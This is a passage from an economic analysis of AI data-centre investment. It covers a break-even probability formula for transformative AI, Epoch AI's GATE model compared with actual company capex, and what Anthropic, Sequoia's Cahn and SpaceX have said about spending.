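In the last column, investment falls to $441 billion a year if no further jump comes, well below what the companies are spending in 2026. Analysts expect capex to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year through 2030, about what the model gives after one further jump. Spending at that level into the 2030s would be stronger evidence that the companies expect AI to keep improving the economy. For now that spending is only a forecast, and even the 20% gain that goes with it is less than a single year of explosive growth.

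The 2.7 figure is also fairly uncertain. If some of the $155 billion in 2022 paid for warehouses and delivery trucks, the original stock of AI capital was smaller and the implied jump is larger. Calculated separately for each company, the figure ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that the managers may be wrong about AI, or may each be investing for a share of the market that they can't all win.

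### The break-even probability

Suppose a data centre has two possible futures. In one, AI transforms the economy, and every dollar of cost brings in V dollars. In the other, there is only ordinary demand, and every dollar of cost brings in v dollars. Both payoffs are in today's money and after running costs, and the cost includes the required return. If p is the probability of the transformative future, the spending breaks even when:

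p × V + (1 − p) × v = 1

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 − v) / (V − v)

If ordinary demand would cover 30% of the cost and the transformative payoff is ten times the cost, p is 0.7 / 9.7, or 7%. If ordinary demand would cover 90%, p falls to 1%. The next table gives p for other combinations.

| Share of cost that ordinary demand covers | Twofold payoff | Tenfold payoff | Hundredfold payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
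| 30% | 41% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same spending is consistent with every number in the table. The equation has three unknowns, so p can't be calculated without assuming values for V and v. If Goldman is right that the companies earn more than 15% on what they have already built, v is above 1 and the spending is justified even with no chance of transformation.

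In 2025 Cahn proposed a measure similar to p, a "market-implied" probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. This probability would depend on total data-centre capex. He compared it with the probability that scientists would estimate from first principles. He thought the two were diverging, because companies were announcing ever larger data centres while prominent researchers were becoming less confident that AGI was close.

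Capex can rise while p, the probability of transformative AI needed to justify the spending, falls. The fourfold rise in AI revenue in 2026 should have raised the companies' estimates of ordinary demand. If they once expected that demand to cover 30% of the cost and now expect it to cover 90%, p would fall from 7% to 1%, assuming transformative AI would pay back ten times the cost. This would be true even if capex had doubled.

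The formula also gives only the minimum chance of transformation that would justify the spending. A manager who put that chance at 50% would be willing to buy the same servers as one who put it at 7%. In theory the more optimistic manager would buy more servers, until the last one only just broke even, but in practice may not be able to get the money, chips or electricity.

### What p leaves out

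Because servers bought in 2026 have to earn most of their money by about 2031, p is only the probability that transformation comes early enough to raise those servers' earnings. Two people who both see a 7% chance of transformative AI by 2031 have the same reason to buy the servers, even if one sees a 60% chance by 2050 and the other thinks it will never happen after 2031.

Transformative AI that arrives within the servers' life may still come too late to justify their cost. Suppose ordinary demand would cover 30% of the cost over five years, and transformation raises the payoff to the same yearly rate as in the tenfold case, but only in the fifth year. Ignoring discounting, the servers bring in 24% of their cost over the first four years and twice their cost in the last. The total payoff is then 2.24 times the cost instead of 10 times, and p rises from 7% to 36%.

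The owners of the data centres also might not keep the gains. If AI made them enormously rich while many other people lost their incomes, governments would be under pressure to tax or redistribute the profits. A June 2026 article by Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, already sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution after AGI.

If the owners expected to keep 30% of the tenfold payoff, V would be 3 and p would be 26%. If they expected to keep 10%, transformation would only repay the cost, and the spending would make sense only if they were certain transformation was coming. So a company could be very confident that AI will be transformative and still spend little, because it doubts it would be allowed to keep enough of the payoff.

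Other explanations have little to do with what managers think AI will become. Companies may spend to match their rivals, and *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR, 2026) quotes a Bank for International Settlements warning that they may over-invest because they think only a few firms will dominate the market. Financing limits reduce spending, since a manager sure of a tenfold payoff still needs lenders and shareholders who agree. Higher risk premiums also reduce it, and in one version of Wachter and Wachter's model, the possibility of further AI booms raises the extra return shareholders demand by about three percentage points.

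### How much a believer would spend

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, starts instead from the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task people do, and calculates how much the world should invest to reach that point.

In the model, a planner runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on better chips and software. The planner also decides how to split computing between training AI and running it. More computing and better software let AI do more tasks, which raises output, and the planner can invest some of the extra output in more AI. The planner tries to maximize households' total benefit from consumption over time, counting each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's.

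In Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), the optimal plan under the default settings immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called that result unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. If an extra $25 trillion of investment brought full automation forward by one year, and each year of full automation was worth $50 trillion, the investment would pay for itself twice over, even if AI produced very little while the investment was under way.

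Potlogea and Ho tried to make the planner more cautious. First they had it underestimate the returns to AI research tenfold, because a real company can't collect all the benefits of its discoveries. This barely changed investment in 2025. Then they added a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, which lowered that investment to about 15% of world output.

| | AI investment ($bn) | Share of world output |
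|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings, 2025 | 25,000 | 24% |
| GATE, more cautious planner, 2025 | about 16,000 | 15% |
| Capex of four US companies, 2025 | 416 | 0.4% |
| Capex of nine US and Chinese companies, 2026 | 957 | 0.7% |

GATE's default figure for 2025 is 60 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent that year. Spending has more than doubled since then, but 15% of world output in 2026 would be about $19 trillion, still 20 times the capex of the nine companies that TrendForce tracks. The comparison isn't exact because GATE's investment also covers chip factories and research, but adding those to the companies' capex would only narrow the gap.

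Even the cautious planner is very optimistic about AI. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI automates 30% of tasks, so even the "bad" outcome is one of the largest economic changes in history. Neither version gives much weight to the possibility that AI turns out to be an ordinary useful technology, like business software. A planner who gave it more weight would presumably invest much less.

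Potlogea and Ho think the result is some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, although they admit they can't fully explain the gap. The other obvious reading is that investors don't expect full automation soon. We can't tell from GATE which is right, because its planner is so different from a real investor. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model has no prices, interest rates or competing companies. The planner counts every benefit to humanity as a return, whereas Microsoft counts only what its customers pay. The planner also doesn't need robots to automate physical work, and knows that any task will become possible with enough computing and innovation.

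No one could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Rapid expansion is more expensive in GATE, but the planner still moves a fifth of the world economy into AI almost at once. Real chip factories take years to build, and their owners are cautious. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn repeats an estimate that TSMC had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%.

Epoch AI warns that the model's results depend on its assumptions and aren't Epoch's own forecasts, but they are still useful as an upper limit. If the world's investors were confident that full automation was a few years away and that they would collect the gains, they would be trying to spend far more than $1 trillion a year, and chip and electricity prices would probably be much higher. Individual managers could still believe this, because one company can't move a fifth of world output into AI.

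### What the spenders say

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the clearest example of someone who spends much less than his beliefs seem to require. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was roughly 50% within one to three years and at least 95% within ten. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could.

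Amodei replied that he was less sure when the revenue would arrive. He thought trillions of dollars might come within a year or two of the technology, but could take as long as five years. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order computing capacity before it knows when the revenue will come.

Amodei illustrated the problem with rough numbers. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027,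 a quarter of the yearly computing bill.

On average this could still be a good bet. A 50% chance of a tenfold payoff is worth five times its cost, and under the break-even formula a company should buy as much computing as possible. But the formula leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, after which a company can't make further bets to recover its loss. Amodei therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars instead of trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might run short of computing if demand grew very quickly.

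That is roughly what happened. By October Anthropic's run-rate was close to the tenfold pace, and the company had resorted to expensive short-term contracts for extra computing. Its caution cost it money, but that was a smaller problem than the risk of bankruptcy.

Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic's caution with the hyperscalers, which commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Alphabet and Microsoft can afford to spend more than Anthropic even if they believe less strongly in AGI, because their other profitable businesses could absorb a large mistake. Amodei had the impression that some companies hadn't worked out the risks and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool." He has an interest in making his competitors look reckless, but if he is right about any of them, that company's spending is weak evidence of its beliefs about AI.

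Amodei thinks spending and expectations match for the industry as a whole. He estimated that companies were building 10–15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this would roughly triple every year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. He finds it hard to imagine that the industry won't earn trillions before 2030. Yet even Amodei suggests that AI might raise economic growth to only 10–20% a year, below the 30% threshold.

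His "country of geniuses" would go well beyond what the investment data imply. Wachter and Wachter interpret it as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times what the AI sector produces in their model at the end of 2027. Reaching that level would take about three further productivity jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario.

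Cahn does think that AGI is an important motive. The Big Technology Podcast introduces an interview with him by saying that the pursuit of AGI is driving companies to keep spending. But in 2025 he thought that Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were going all in on AGI, while Microsoft and Amazon seemed more interested in getting customers to use existing models. Amazon and Microsoft account for more than half of the capex that the four largest spenders plan for 2026. If Cahn was right about them and their priorities haven't changed, most of that money is a bet on adoption.

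At the end of 2025 Cahn predicted that 2026 would bring delays for both data centres and AGI. He described a new consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, and warned that the data centres under construction might be out of date by then.

There was less consensus than he suggested. In March 2026 the median forecast for AGI's arrival on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2028, according to Wachter and Wachter. Spending also accelerated, and in July Cahn attributed this to AI agents that can work on long tasks, which customers were already paying for. Sales of those agents raise v in the break-even formula, which makes the spending easier to explain without AGI.

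Cahn has also argued that believing in AI is not a reason to build quickly. In Sequoia's article on the game theory of capex, he imagines a company with no competitors that is certain AI will be as important as the internet. He thinks it would wait for some revenue, see how well the new cooling systems worked, and avoid buying several years' worth of equipment that better models might make obsolete. On this view, the speed of the build-out reflects competition at least as much as confidence in AI.

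SpaceX made the most extravagant claim when it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026. It put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion a year, only slightly less than the output of the United States. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that AI makes up 93% of the total.

Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) explains that SpaceX's total addressable market, which leaves out China and Russia, is the most the company could earn if it won every possible customer. It isn't a forecast. Most of the AI part, $22.7 trillion, is for business applications. Wachter and Wachter traced that number to an estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026, so it includes much spending unrelated to AI.

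If AI companies earned $26.5 trillion a year and captured 30% of the value they created, AI would be producing $88 trillion of value a year. Adding that over five years would raise world growth by about 12 percentage points a year, less than half of the 30% threshold. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has predicted similar growth, with the economy doubling in five or six years.

Musk may well believe this, but SpaceX's spending doesn't depend on it. If its AI computing keeps paying for itself in about a year, as the company says it does now, ordinary customers will have covered the cost of the servers long before the economy could double.
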